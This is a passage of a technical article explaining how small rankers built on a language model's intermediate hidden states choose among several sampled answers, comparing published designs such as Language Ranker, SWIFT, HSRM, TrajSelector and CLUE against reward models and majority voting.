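# Ranking a Language Model's Answers from Its Intermediate Hidden States

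## Background on sampling several answers and picking one

A hidden-state ranker is a small scoring model that picks one of several answers a language model has written to the same question. It uses vectors that the language model computed while writing, so it doesn't need to process the text of the answers again. Generating several answers is useful because language models are inconsistent. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so a second attempt at a question can turn out differently from the first. A model that is usually wrong on a single attempt will often be right at least once in several attempts.

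In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to sample 10,000 solutions to each of 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct on 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts per problem, and on 98.44% with 10,000. But someone using the model needs one answer. Among the usual methods of choosing one, the largest improvement between 100 and 10,000 attempts was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly.

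The gap closes when a program can check the answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, another model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250, because unit tests could identify a working repair. Most questions have no such checker, so the gain from extra attempts depends on the method used to choose among the answers.

The generator is the language model that writes the answers, and a candidate is one of the N answers it samples for a question. Best-of-N means sampling N candidates and returning the one that a scorer ranks highest. Oracle accuracy, also written pass@N, is the share of questions for which at least one of the N candidates is correct. A perfect scorer would reach this accuracy, so it is the upper limit for best-of-N.

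### What repeated sampling can and cannot deliver

If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The oracle accuracy on that question is the probability that at least one succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, if the generator answers a question correctly with probability 0.4, eight attempts all fail with probability 0.6^8, or about 0.017, so at least one is correct with probability of about 0.98. Picking one of the eight at random still gives a correct answer only 40% of the time. How far accuracy rises from 0.40 toward 0.98 depends on how well the chooser identifies correct answers.

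Extra attempts help less on real sets of questions, because success rates usually vary from question to question. Suppose half the questions have p = 0.75 and half have p = 0.05. The average is still 0.4, but eight attempts give an oracle accuracy of only 0.67, since they include a correct answer for nearly all of the easy questions but for only about 34% of the hard ones. In the extreme case, where the generator always succeeds on 40% of the questions and never on the rest, further attempts add nothing.

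*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in results from the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially with the number of attempts k, as the formula predicts. The average over problems improved far more slowly, with −log(average pass@k) following a power law, roughly a·k^(−b). This happened because a tail of problems had tiny success rates, and once many attempts have solved the easier problems, further improvement depends mostly on that tail.

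### Majority voting

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, is the simplest way to pick an answer and needs no scorer. It extracts the final answer from each candidate and returns the most common one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) tested it with 40 samples per question on four language models. All four did much better at arithmetic than when they gave a single answer built from the most probable token at each step. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual rationale, which is that many lines of reasoning lead to the same correct answer, while mistakes tend to produce different answers.

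For the earlier question with p = 0.4, the correct answer will usually get the most votes if the wrong attempts end in many different answers. If they all end in the same wrong answer, a vote among eight candidates (with a coin flip to break ties) is right about 29% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt, and adding candidates pushes the figure towards zero. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows more generally that, as samples accumulate, the accuracy of majority voting converges to a limit that depends only on the generator's distribution over answers. This explains why voting accuracy levelled off in the results of Brown and colleagues, where a rare correct solution could not change which answer was most common. Voting also requires short answers that a program can compare, so it is of little use for essays.

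### Reward models and process reward models

A selection method can pick out a rare correct answer only if it uses the content of each candidate. That content seems informative. Brown and colleagues graded the written reasoning behind 105 correct answers to grade-school word problems and judged over 90% of it sound, even on problems that the generator seldom got right, so most of these answers were not lucky guesses.

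A reward model is a separate model, usually a language model itself, that takes a question and an answer as text and outputs a score. Using one to pick answers on reasoning tasks goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which called it a verifier. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on grade-school word problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer. They then trained a second model to predict those labels from the problem and the solution. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions per problem and returned the one with the highest verifier score. This method, with 6 billion parameters in each of the two models, slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters that answered once.

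Several details of that work are relevant to later rankers that use less computation. The verifier was a copy of the generator, trained further and given two extra parameters, a gain and a bias applied to the output for a reserved token. Nearly all of its computation was therefore ordinary language-model processing of text that the generator had just produced. Cobbe and colleagues kept the two models separate to prevent overfitting, but said that combining them should be possible in principle. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, and suggested that the verifier might rely on fairly coarse cues. Accuracy rose only up to about 400 candidates per problem, then began to fall. They attributed the decline to wider searches finding more wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly, which is a risk with any imperfect scorer.

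The 2021 verifier is an outcome reward model, which estimates the probability that the final answer is right. A process reward model instead scores each reasoning step, given the question and the steps before it. These definitions follow *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024). *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two kinds of training by having the resulting models choose among 500 candidates. Step-level training gave better choices at every amount of training data tested.

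Step labels are hard to obtain, however. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes methods ranging from human annotation to full automation, which trade fidelity against scale. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model without step labels, using only 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong. The model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the faulty step in a solution, ahead of every other trained process reward model in the comparison. It does this by writing out a chain of reasoning about each candidate before giving a verdict, which requires generating more text for every candidate.

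### Measuring whether a scorer can choose

The standard measure of how well a score separates correct from incorrect answers is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one, counting ties as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC compares a correct and an incorrect answer, and its value depends heavily on where the two come from. Pooled AUROC draws them from the answers to all questions combined. Within-question AUROC compares only answers to the same question and then averages over questions, leaving out any question whose candidates are all correct or all incorrect.

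*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a score's AUROC is high for pooled answers but no better than chance within each question. Two questions have ten answers each. Nine of the answers to the first question are correct, and all ten score 1. One of the answers to the second is correct, and all ten score 0. The pooled set has ten correct and ten incorrect answers, which makes 100 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 81 pairs, the two tie in 18, and the incorrect answer scores higher in one, so the pooled AUROC is 0.9. Within each question every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score can't help pick an answer, even though it identifies the easier question.

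Best-of-N compares only candidates for the same question. Any part of a score that reflects the question alone, such as its difficulty, adds the same amount to all N candidates and cannot change which one ranks first. That part can raise pooled AUROC but not within-question AUROC, so only within-question AUROC measures how well a score picks among answers. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* that a scorer with a high pooled AUROC ranked answers to the same question only weakly.

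Even within-question AUROC is an average over pairs of candidates, whereas selection depends on which candidate ranks first. If one of eight candidates is correct and a scorer ranks it second, it beats six of its seven rivals, for a within-question AUROC of 0.86, but best-of-8 still returns a wrong answer. Final accuracy alone can also mislead, at least when the scores serve as weights in a vote. In another example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five candidates share a wrong answer and score 1 each, while the correct one scores 2. The scorer ranks the correct candidate first, but the wrong answer wins the vote by 4 to 2. It therefore helps to have both within-question AUROC and final accuracy, as *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) reports for a ranker of the kind described below.

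### Hidden states, probes and the idea of reusing them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position, or place in the sequence of tokens, has its own running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream.

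Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier positions to the current one, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Both add their results to the running vector. Each layer's additions stay available to later layers unless one of them cancels them. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token, and the model draws its next token at random, favoring tokens with higher scores.

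A hidden state is this running vector after a given layer, at a given token position (*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses the two terms interchangeably). The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, which are typical dimensions for a small open model. A 1,000-token answer therefore has 32,000 hidden states. Layer 19 of that model is at a relative depth of about 0.6, meaning 60% of the way from input to output. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the hidden states at the last position can reflect the entire text. This makes the last position an obvious place to look for signs of a finished answer's quality.

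A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a generator's hidden states without changing the generator's weights. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the term for image-recognition networks and compared probes to thermometers that measure a system at many points without disturbing it. To predict whether an answer is correct, a linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, sums the results, adds a learned constant b, and maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, written σ(w·h + b). For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 parameters.

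It is easy to read too much into a successful probe because probing is a correlational method, as the glossary of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes. If a probe predicts correctness, the hidden state contains something correlated with correctness. That might be the soundness of the particular answer or only the easiness of the question, and the generator may not use it. Alain and Bengio also warn about fitting too many features at once, since a large enough classifier can fit even random labels, which makes its measurements meaningless.

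The probe suggests a way to save some of the computation a reward model needs. In *Language Ranker*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to a recommender system, in which one stage retrieves plausible items and another ranks them using features the first stage has already extracted. They argue that a reward model discards the language model's features and extracts its own from the raw text. Li and Zhu make the same criticism of text-based verifiers in general.

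The alternative is to save some of the hidden states while the generator writes each candidate, score them with a probe or a small network, and return the candidate with the highest score. This requires access to the generator's internals, which text-only interfaces do not give. Most of the evidence comes from open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters working on mathematics, code and factual questions. The method avoids the computation a reward model needs to reread every candidate, but it is only worthwhile if hidden states separate right from wrong answers to the same question about as well as the reward model does.

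## How a small ranker is built on hidden states

Anyone building a hidden-state ranker has to choose which token positions and layers to take vectors from, how to turn those vectors into a score, and how to train the scorer on answers labelled right or wrong. Five published designs differ in these choices. Language Ranker, from Zhang and colleagues, uses the fewest vectors, one for the question and one for each candidate answer, so it is the easiest to follow step by step.

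### One vector for the question and one for each answer

Zhang and colleagues choose one layer in advance, about 60% of the way from input to output in their main experiments. After the generator processes the instruction (the question plus any directions about format), they store that layer's hidden state at the instruction's last token as vector i. The generator then writes K candidate answers, and they store the same layer's hidden state at the last token of each as vectors r₁ to r_K. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of their generators, each vector has 4,096 numbers. With ten candidates, the ranker's whole input is eleven vectors.

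Generation does not always produce the hidden states at an answer's last token. A generator draws each token from the hidden states at the previous position, and it computes the states at the token's own position only when that token is fed back in as input. For the last word of an answer this happens anyway, because the generator must process that word before it can produce the special token that ends the answer. For the end token itself, or for an answer cut off at a length limit, generation normally stops first, and getting the hidden state means running the generator for one more position. This takes very little computation compared with writing the answer, but it is an exception to the statement by Zhang and colleagues that, in theory, their method needs no extra computation to obtain its features.

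A learned projection then shrinks every vector from 4,096 numbers to 64. The next stage comes in two versions:

- The pointwise ranker puts each projected vector through the same multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them. It handles each candidate separately.
- The listwise ranker puts all K + 1 projected vectors through one transformer block together. Attention inside the block carries information between candidates, so the score of one can depend on its rivals.

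Both versions end with a vector i′ for the instruction and a vector r′ for each candidate. A candidate's score is the cosine similarity of the two, (i′ · r′) / (|i′| |r′|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

Most of the ranker's parameters are in the projection, which has 4,096 × 64 = 262,144 weights. The pointwise ranker adds an MLP that widens 64 numbers to 256 and narrows them again, which takes 2 × 64 × 256 = 32,768 weights and brings the total to 294,912. The listwise ranker instead adds a standard transformer block, with four 64 × 64 attention matrices and an MLP the same size as the pointwise ranker's. The block has 49,152 weights and brings the total to 311,296. Zhang and colleagues list 0.28M and 0.30M, which match these totals if M means 2^20 (1,048,576) instead of a million.

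### An example with invented numbers

Suppose hidden states have three numbers instead of 4,096, and the projection turns (a, b, c) into (a + c, b − c). The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the MLP to keep the arithmetic short. The instruction's hidden state is (2, 1, 1), which projects to (3, 0), a vector of length 3.

| Candidate | Hidden state at last token | After projection | Length | Cosine with (3, 0) |
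|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4, 1) | (4, 3) | 5 | 12 / (3 × 5) = 0.8 |
| B | (4, 10, 2) | (6, 8) | 10 | 18 / (3 × 10) = 0.6 |
| C | (−2, 3, −1) | (−3, 4) | 5 | −9 / (3 × 5) = −0.6 |

The ranker returns A. Candidate B has the larger dot product with the instruction, 18 against 12, but only because its vector is longer, and cosine similarity divides out length. The result also depends on the instruction. If the instruction had projected to (1, 2), the same three answers would have scored 0.89, 0.98 and 0.45, and the ranker would have returned B.

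### Training on the generator's own answers

The ranker is trained on the generator's own answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each training question at a temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely tokens more probable and the answers more varied. For mathematics, they used 1,000 MATH problems, which gave 100,000 answers, and labelled an answer correct if its final result matched the reference. For code, they ran each program against test cases. If their script could not extract a result from an answer, they counted the answer as wrong, so a ranker can gain some accuracy by spotting unfinished or badly formatted answers.

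For the listwise ranker, they drew groups of ten answers to the same question and discarded any group whose answers were all correct or all incorrect. The training target divides a probability of 1 equally among the correct answers in a group. The softmax function, exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j), turns the ranker's scores into predicted probabilities. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the predicted probabilities, which is zero when they match. In the example above, the softmax of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.6 is 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12. If A is the only correct answer, the loss is −ln 0.48, or 0.73. If B is the only correct answer, the loss is 0.93, and training would adjust the weights to raise B's score relative to the other two.

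The pointwise ranker uses a simpler loss, cross-entropy, with σ(s) as the probability that an answer is correct. The loss is −ln σ(s) for a correct answer and −ln(1 − σ(s)) for an incorrect one.

Neither output is a real estimate of that probability, because a cosine cannot exceed 1 and the published formulas do not rescale it. With one correct answer among ten, even perfect scores (1 for the correct answer and −1 for the rest) give the correct answer a softmax probability of only 0.45, and σ(s) always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Selection is unaffected because it depends only on the order of the scores.

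General instructions often have no right answer to check, so Zhang and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, grade answers to them from 0 to 5. They replaced the cosine with a learned linear function of i′ and r′ joined end to end, and trained it to minimize the squared error against the grades. In the pointwise version, this function adds one term from the instruction and one from the answer. The instruction's term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. In the listwise version, the instruction can still affect the ranking because attention has already mixed it into each r′.

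### What each part of Language Ranker contributes

Zhang and colleagues removed or enlarged parts of the ranker and measured accuracy on 1,000 MATH test problems, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator.

| Version | Listwise accuracy (%) | Pointwise accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranker | 46.3 | 45.8 |
| Four blocks instead of one | 46.9 | 46.3 |
| No projection | 46.4 | 46.0 |
| One learned vector in place of the instruction's | 44.2 | 44.1 |
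| No MLP | not applicable | 42.5 |

Without the projection, the later stages work on vectors of 4,096 numbers and grow to 192M weights (listwise) or 128M (pointwise), but accuracy rose by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. Differences that small mean little, since the listwise ranker's accuracy ranged from 45.7% to 46.3% across different choices of optimizer, learning rate and similar settings.

The instruction vector matters more. Replacing it with a single learned vector loses about two points in both versions. The cosine compares i with each candidate's r, so i sets the direction in which a good answer should lie. This helps even though i is identical for all candidates and each r already comes from a generator that has processed the question, because i lets the direction differ from question to question, while a single learned vector fixes it for all of them.

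Removing the MLP caused the largest drop, 3.3 points. Without it, the score can only measure how similar an answer's vector is to the instruction's after both pass through the same projection, and a correct answer need not resemble its question in this way. The drop therefore doesn't show that judging correctness requires a nonlinear scorer. The test lacks a comparison with an ordinary linear probe on r alone, which could learn any direction.

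### Using every token and every layer

Language Ranker relies on the hidden state at one position in one layer to reflect the quality of a whole answer. SWIFT (Simple Weighted Intrinsic Feedback Technique), which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, uses the hidden states from all positions and layers. Guo, Wu and Yu first presented the method as ELHSR (Efficient Linear Hidden State Reward) in *Reward Inside the Model*.

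For each token t of an answer, SWIFT joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector h_t and computes two numbers from it, both by linear functions:

- a reward, r_t = w · h_t + b, which can be any number
- a gate, g_t = σ(u · h_t + a), which lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the token's weight

The answer's score R is the weighted average of the rewards:

R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t

If all the gates are close to zero, a tiny constant replaces the denominator. Suppose an answer has three tokens with rewards of 1, 1 and −4. A plain average gives −0.67. If the gates are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, R is −3, because the third token gets most of the weight.

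The gate is the only part of SWIFT that goes beyond a linear probe. If all gates were equal, averaging the rewards would be the same as applying w and b to the average hidden state. When Guo and colleagues removed the gate, average accuracy on MATH fell from 57.5% to 54.8% across three generators and three numbers of candidates, with a drop in all nine settings. In the nine scored answers they print, the largest contributions, positive or negative, tend to come from numbers, mathematical symbols, words such as "answer", and the token that ends the turn. In one wrong solution, the gate times the reward was −18.63 at the end token, far larger in magnitude than at any other token shown. Although SWIFT uses every token, it may rely heavily on the end of the answer, as Language Ranker does.

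For Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT's scorer has 270,336 weights plus two constants. It uses the model's 32 layers and the embedding, the vector that represents a token before the first layer, which makes 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers per token. Each number has one weight for the reward and another for the gate, so the total is 2 × 33 × 4,096 = 270,336. This matches the 2.7 × 10⁵ that Guo and colleagues report. Without the embedding, the total would be 262,144, which rounds to 2.6 × 10⁵. They also trained a version on layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 only, which needs 32,768 weights.

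SWIFT is about as small as Language Ranker, although its input is far larger. Language Ranker uses most of its weights to compress a single layer to 64 numbers, which a nonlinear network then combines. SWIFT instead applies a linear function directly to 33 vectors.

For each dataset, Guo and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 6,000 training questions, which gives 48,000 labelled answers. They set aside a fifth of the data to decide when to stop training. The loss is cross-entropy on σ(R), computed for each answer separately.

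The input is awkward to store because a 1,000-token answer yields about 135 million numbers (33 × 4,096 × 1,000). The *SWIFT* code release (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has a memory-saving training option that recomputes these numbers by feeding each question and answer back into the generator, instead of keeping them. The scoring script takes saved text and the generator's name as inputs, which suggests that it recomputes them too. Recomputing the numbers is convenient for research, but it requires the rereading that hidden-state rankers are supposed to avoid. A deployed system would have to collect the states during generation.

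### Using the ends of reasoning steps

A written solution to a mathematics problem usually has several steps, and the end of each step is a natural place to take a vector. HSRM (Hidden-State Reward Model), from Li and Zhu, splits a solution at blank lines and at certain punctuation followed by a line break. It takes the generator's hidden state, from the last layer by default, at the token just before each split and at the final token. This gives at most 100 vectors per solution.

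A projection shortens each vector to 256 numbers. A two-layer transformer encoder then processes the sequence, so each step's vector can include information from the other steps. HSRM averages the encoder's outputs over the steps, normalizes the result and applies a linear function to get one score.

For Qwen3-1.7B, whose vectors have 2,048 numbers, the projection has 2,048 × 256 = 524,288 weights. Each of the two encoder layers has about 12 × 256², or 786,432, which brings the total to 2.10 million. Adding small terms such as biases brings it close to the 2.12 million that Li and Zhu report. They say that only the projection changes with the generator, so the total for Qwen3-14B, whose vectors have 5,120 numbers, should be about 2.9 million. They report about 3.4 million, which is harder to explain.

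The encoder mattered little. Li and Zhu tried a simpler network of 0.40 million parameters that processes each step separately and averages the results. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, the simpler network reached 85.8% accuracy and the full encoder 85.6%. Neither was better on every combination of dataset and generator. Together with the small gains from enlarging Language Ranker, this suggests that a scorer needs little capacity once it has the right vectors.

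Li and Zhu sampled 64 solutions per training problem but used few problems: 500 from GSM8K, 150 each from MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, and 20 from the AIME competition. They labelled solutions by automatic comparison with the reference answer, then had a language model check those that had not matched. This check changed 7,788 of about 255,000 labels, nearly all from wrong to right, because the comparison had missed correct answers in unusual formats. Without this correction, HSRM would have been trained on thousands of correct solutions marked as wrong, and might have learned to prefer conventional formatting.

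*TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses last-layer vectors from the ends of steps, but its scorer is itself a language model. The generator, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, writes a long stretch of reasoning before its answer, and TrajSelector splits that reasoning into steps at blank lines. A linear map converts each step's vector to the format of the scorer, Qwen3-0.6B-Base (600 million parameters), which takes these vectors in place of word embeddings. A small network on top gives each step probabilities of being right, wrong or neutral. A solution's score is the average probability of "right" over its steps.

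Yu and colleagues had no labels for individual steps, so they gave every step the label of the final answer. Many of those labels must be false, since a failed solution can contain many sound steps. The neutral class is meant to reduce the effect of these errors. Each step adds −log(p_right + p_neutral) to the loss in a correct solution and −log(p_wrong + p_neutral) in an incorrect one, so the model can call a step neutral without penalty when its label fits badly. Yu and colleagues found that three classes gave better selection than an ordinary two-class loss, although a model that called every step neutral would have a loss of zero and could not rank anything. Their training set has about 133,700 solutions, half correct and half incorrect. The scorer has 600 million parameters, over 2,000 times as many as SWIFT, so it is small only in comparison with the 7-billion-parameter process reward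 models that Yu and colleagues want to replace.

### Measuring distance to an average correct answer

*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses no trained scorer. It also applies to generators that think before they answer. For each solution, it subtracts the hidden states at the marker that opens the thinking part from those at the marker that closes it, at every layer. The result, Δ, has one vector per layer and represents how the hidden state changed during the reasoning.

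They then average Δ over 10,000 correct solutions and, separately, over 10,000 incorrect ones to get two reference points. The solutions come from older AIME problems and the harder levels of MATH, with 32 samples per problem. To judge a new solution, they measure its straight-line distance to each reference point in each layer, average over layers, and assign the solution to the nearer point. To rank candidates, they use only the distance to the average correct solution, ranking the closest first.

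In ranking, subtracting the opening state adjusts the target to each question. Liang and colleagues say the subtraction removes the influence of the prompt, which is a less exact description for this use. All candidates for one question share the same text up to the opening marker, so they share the same opening state. Measuring how far Δ is from the average correct solution is therefore the same as measuring how far the closing state is from the opening state plus that average. Language Ranker similarly has a different direction for each question.

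CLUE has no trainable parameters, but it needs labelled answers as much as the trained rankers do. It also stores two numbers for every layer and dimension, as many as SWIFT has weights for the same layers. Training can give SWIFT a weight near zero for a dimension that varies a lot but is unrelated to correctness. CLUE uses straight-line distance, which counts every dimension equally, so such a dimension adds noise to its ranking.

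### Choosing tokens, layers and a loss

| Design | Token positions | Layers | Size of scorer | Use of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language Ranker | Last token of the instruction and of each answer | One, at about 60% depth | 0.3 million | Pooled (pointwise) or groups within a question (listwise) |
| SWIFT | Every token of the answer | All | 0.27 million for an 8B generator | Pooled |
| HSRM | End of each step | Last | 2 to 3 million | Pairs within a question |
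| TrajSelector | End of each step in the thinking part | Last | 600 million | Pooled, copied to every step |
| CLUE | Start and end of the thinking part | All | Two stored averages | Pooled |

Li and Zhu tested how much the extra token positions add. On GSM8K with Qwen3-1.7B, HSRM reached 86.1% accuracy with only the last hidden state and 86.3% with the states from all steps, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Within-question AUROC rose a little more, from 0.691 to 0.714. The last position therefore already contains most of what HSRM can use, at least for short solutions to easy problems.

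Using more positions can even make a ranker worse when the generator thinks before answering. On MATH-500, Li and Zhu compared an HSRM that used step ends from the entire output with one that used only those after the thinking. Leaving out the thinking raised within-question AUROC by 0.07, to 0.74, for the 1.7B generator and by 0.21, to 0.88, for the 4B one, although accuracy rose by less than two points. They suggest that a hidden state from the middle of the thinking may reflect a mistake that the generator later corrects. If so, TrajSelector's average over every thinking step includes many vectors that carry little information about the final answer. CLUE avoids most of this problem by using only the two ends. However, the comparison covers only two generators and one dataset, and TrajSelector's much larger scorer may be better at discounting abandoned attempts.

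The designs differ most visibly in which layers they use. One uses a layer past the middle, two use the last layer, and two use all of them. Using every layer avoids having to pick one, but it makes the input much longer.

The loss determines which information lowers the training error. Pooled cross-entropy treats each answer separately, while HSRM's loss uses only pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. A pair with scores s_i (correct) and s_j (incorrect) adds log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))), which is small when the correct answer scores much higher. The loss for a question is the average over its pairs. Questions whose answers are all correct or all incorrect have no pairs, so they don't contribute.

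The invented scores from earlier show how the pairwise loss differs from pooled cross-entropy. Suppose A is the only correct answer and an unbounded scorer gives A, B and C scores of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.6. The pair A and B adds 0.60 and the pair A and C adds 0.22, so the average pairwise loss is 0.41. The pooled cross-entropy is 0.62. Subtracting 1 from all three scores leaves the ranking and the pairwise loss unchanged, but the cross-entropy falls to 0.50 because two of the three answers are wrong and should have low scores. A scorer trained on pooled labels can therefore reduce its loss by recognizing that a question is hard, which doesn't help it choose among the answers. Language Ranker's listwise loss avoids this problem, as HSRM's loss does, because adding a constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged.

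The advantage is less clear in experiments. Li and Zhu trained HSRM with three losses on answers from Qwen3-1.7B. On GSM8K, the pairwise loss gave 85.9% accuracy and pooled cross-entropy gave 83.9%. On MATH-500, the figures were 66.9% and 66.6%, too close to be a real difference given the variation between runs. Within-question AUROC was about 0.03 higher with the pairwise loss on both datasets. The third loss, ListMLE, requires a complete order even among equally correct answers, and its results fell between those of the other two on each measure.

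Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison for SWIFT on MATH and got the opposite order. Pooled cross-entropy averaged 57.5%, compared with 57.0% for a pairwise loss with the same formula as HSRM's. The half-point difference is too small to establish that pooling is better, but the result shows that a scorer trained on pooled labels can select just as well. The amount of data may explain the discrepancy. SWIFT had 6,000 training questions with eight answers each, so learning which individual questions were hard would not have reduced its loss much, and many questions would have had few or no mixed pairs. HSRM had at most 500 questions with 64 answers each, which makes individual questions easier to memorize and supplies far more pairs per question. Neither group tested this explanation by varying the number of questions and the number of answers per question.

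## Accuracy in direct comparisons with reward models

All five groups compared their designs with methods that read text, but their baselines differed widely. The fairest comparison is with a reward model that starts from the same language model as the generator and is trained on labelled answers to the same questions, because the two scorers then differ mainly in whether they reuse the generator's hidden states or process the text again. Only Zhang and colleagues, who built Language Ranker, trained such reward models.

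### Reward models built from the generator

Zhang and colleagues had each scorer choose from ten candidates at a time, on up to three tasks per generator. The tasks were MATH (1,000 test questions), MBPP (500), which asks for short Python programs, and xLAM (500), which tests function calling. In function calling, the generator must name the right software functions and fill in their arguments. For each task, they trained one reward model from GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 137 million parameters, and a much larger one from the generator. They trained the larger one with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

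| Generator | Task | Listwise ranker (%) | Pointwise ranker (%) | Reward model from generator (%) | Reward model from GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 46.3 | 45.8 | 45.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MBPP | 54.5 | 55.1 | 52.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | xLAM | 32.6 | 30.4 | 32.8 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 74.8 | 75.2 | 74.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MBPP | 63.2 | 62.7 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
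| Qwen2.5-7B | xLAM | 71.0 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MATH | 81.1 | 81.3 | 80.7 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MBPP | 74.2 | 74.6 | 75.9 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | xLAM | 72.8 | 72.4 | 73.6 | 68.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | MATH | 72.2 | 72.4 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | MBPP | 51.4 | 51.7 | 50.9 | 50.3 |

The listwise ranker beat the GPT-2 reward model in every row, by 1.1 to 6.8 points. It also beat the reward model built from the generator in eight of the eleven rows, but its average lead over all eleven was half a point. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points on 1,000 questions and 2.2 points on 500. Two scorers that choose from the same candidates share some of this error, so the difference between their scores is more precise than either score, but a one-point gap in a single row is still weak evidence. The results suggest that the ranker, with about 0.3 million parameters,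 is about as accurate as a reward model with 4 to 32 billion.

The table does not show the ranker gaining on the large reward model as the generator gets larger. The ranker's average lead was 0.9 points with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.4 with Qwen2.5-7B. With Qwen2.5-32B it trailed by 0.7, because the reward model scored higher on both code and function calling. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small rankers can adapt to still larger generators because the features become more expressive, but three generators from two model families are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

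Better training might have helped the reward models. On MATH with Llama-3.1-8B, the large reward model's accuracy ranged from 41.2% to 45.1% over eight combinations of learning rate and batch size, averaging 43.1%. The listwise ranker's accuracy varied by only 0.6 points. The table gives the best result for each method, so an untuned reward model would usually do worse than the table suggests. But at the larger of the two batch sizes, the reward model did best with the highest learning rate tested, so a wider search might have found a better rate. The Gemma results also suggest weak training, because the reward model built from a 4-billion-parameter generator did no better on MATH than one built from GPT-2, which is about 30 times smaller.

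The tie might not hold with larger training sets. The MATH training set had 1,000 questions and the MBPP set had 374. A model with billions of parameters can probably make more use of additional labelled answers than a ranker whose accuracy levels off early.

### Recovery from noisy sampling

Language Ranker's most impressive result is its improvement over a single answer. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the first sampled answer was right 25.1% of the time, while the listwise ranker's choice was right 46.3% of the time. However, Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.5, which makes individual answers much worse.

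Sampling at temperature T replaces each token's probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose that at each of 100 points in an answer, the generator gives a good token a probability of 0.99 and a bad token that ruins the answer a probability of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, about 37% of answers contain no bad tokens. At 1.5, the good token's probability falls to about 0.955, and only about 1% of answers contain none.

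Guo and colleagues sampled from the same Llama model at a temperature of 1.0 and found that a single answer to a MATH question was right 47.2% of the time, slightly more often than Language Ranker's choice from ten noisy answers was. They also used top-p sampling, which in their setup drew only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. In the example above, this would exclude the ruinous token.

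The two results aren't strictly comparable. The prompts differ, and Guo and colleagues tested 500 problems instead of 1,000. They also accepted equivalent forms of an answer, such as 6/5 and 1.2, while Zhang and colleagues required an exact match. These differences could account for several of the 22 points between the two single-answer scores.

Zhang and colleagues also ran beam search, which provides a cleaner check. Beam search uses no random sampling or trained scorer. It builds several partial answers at once, keeps the most probable ones at each step, and returns one answer.

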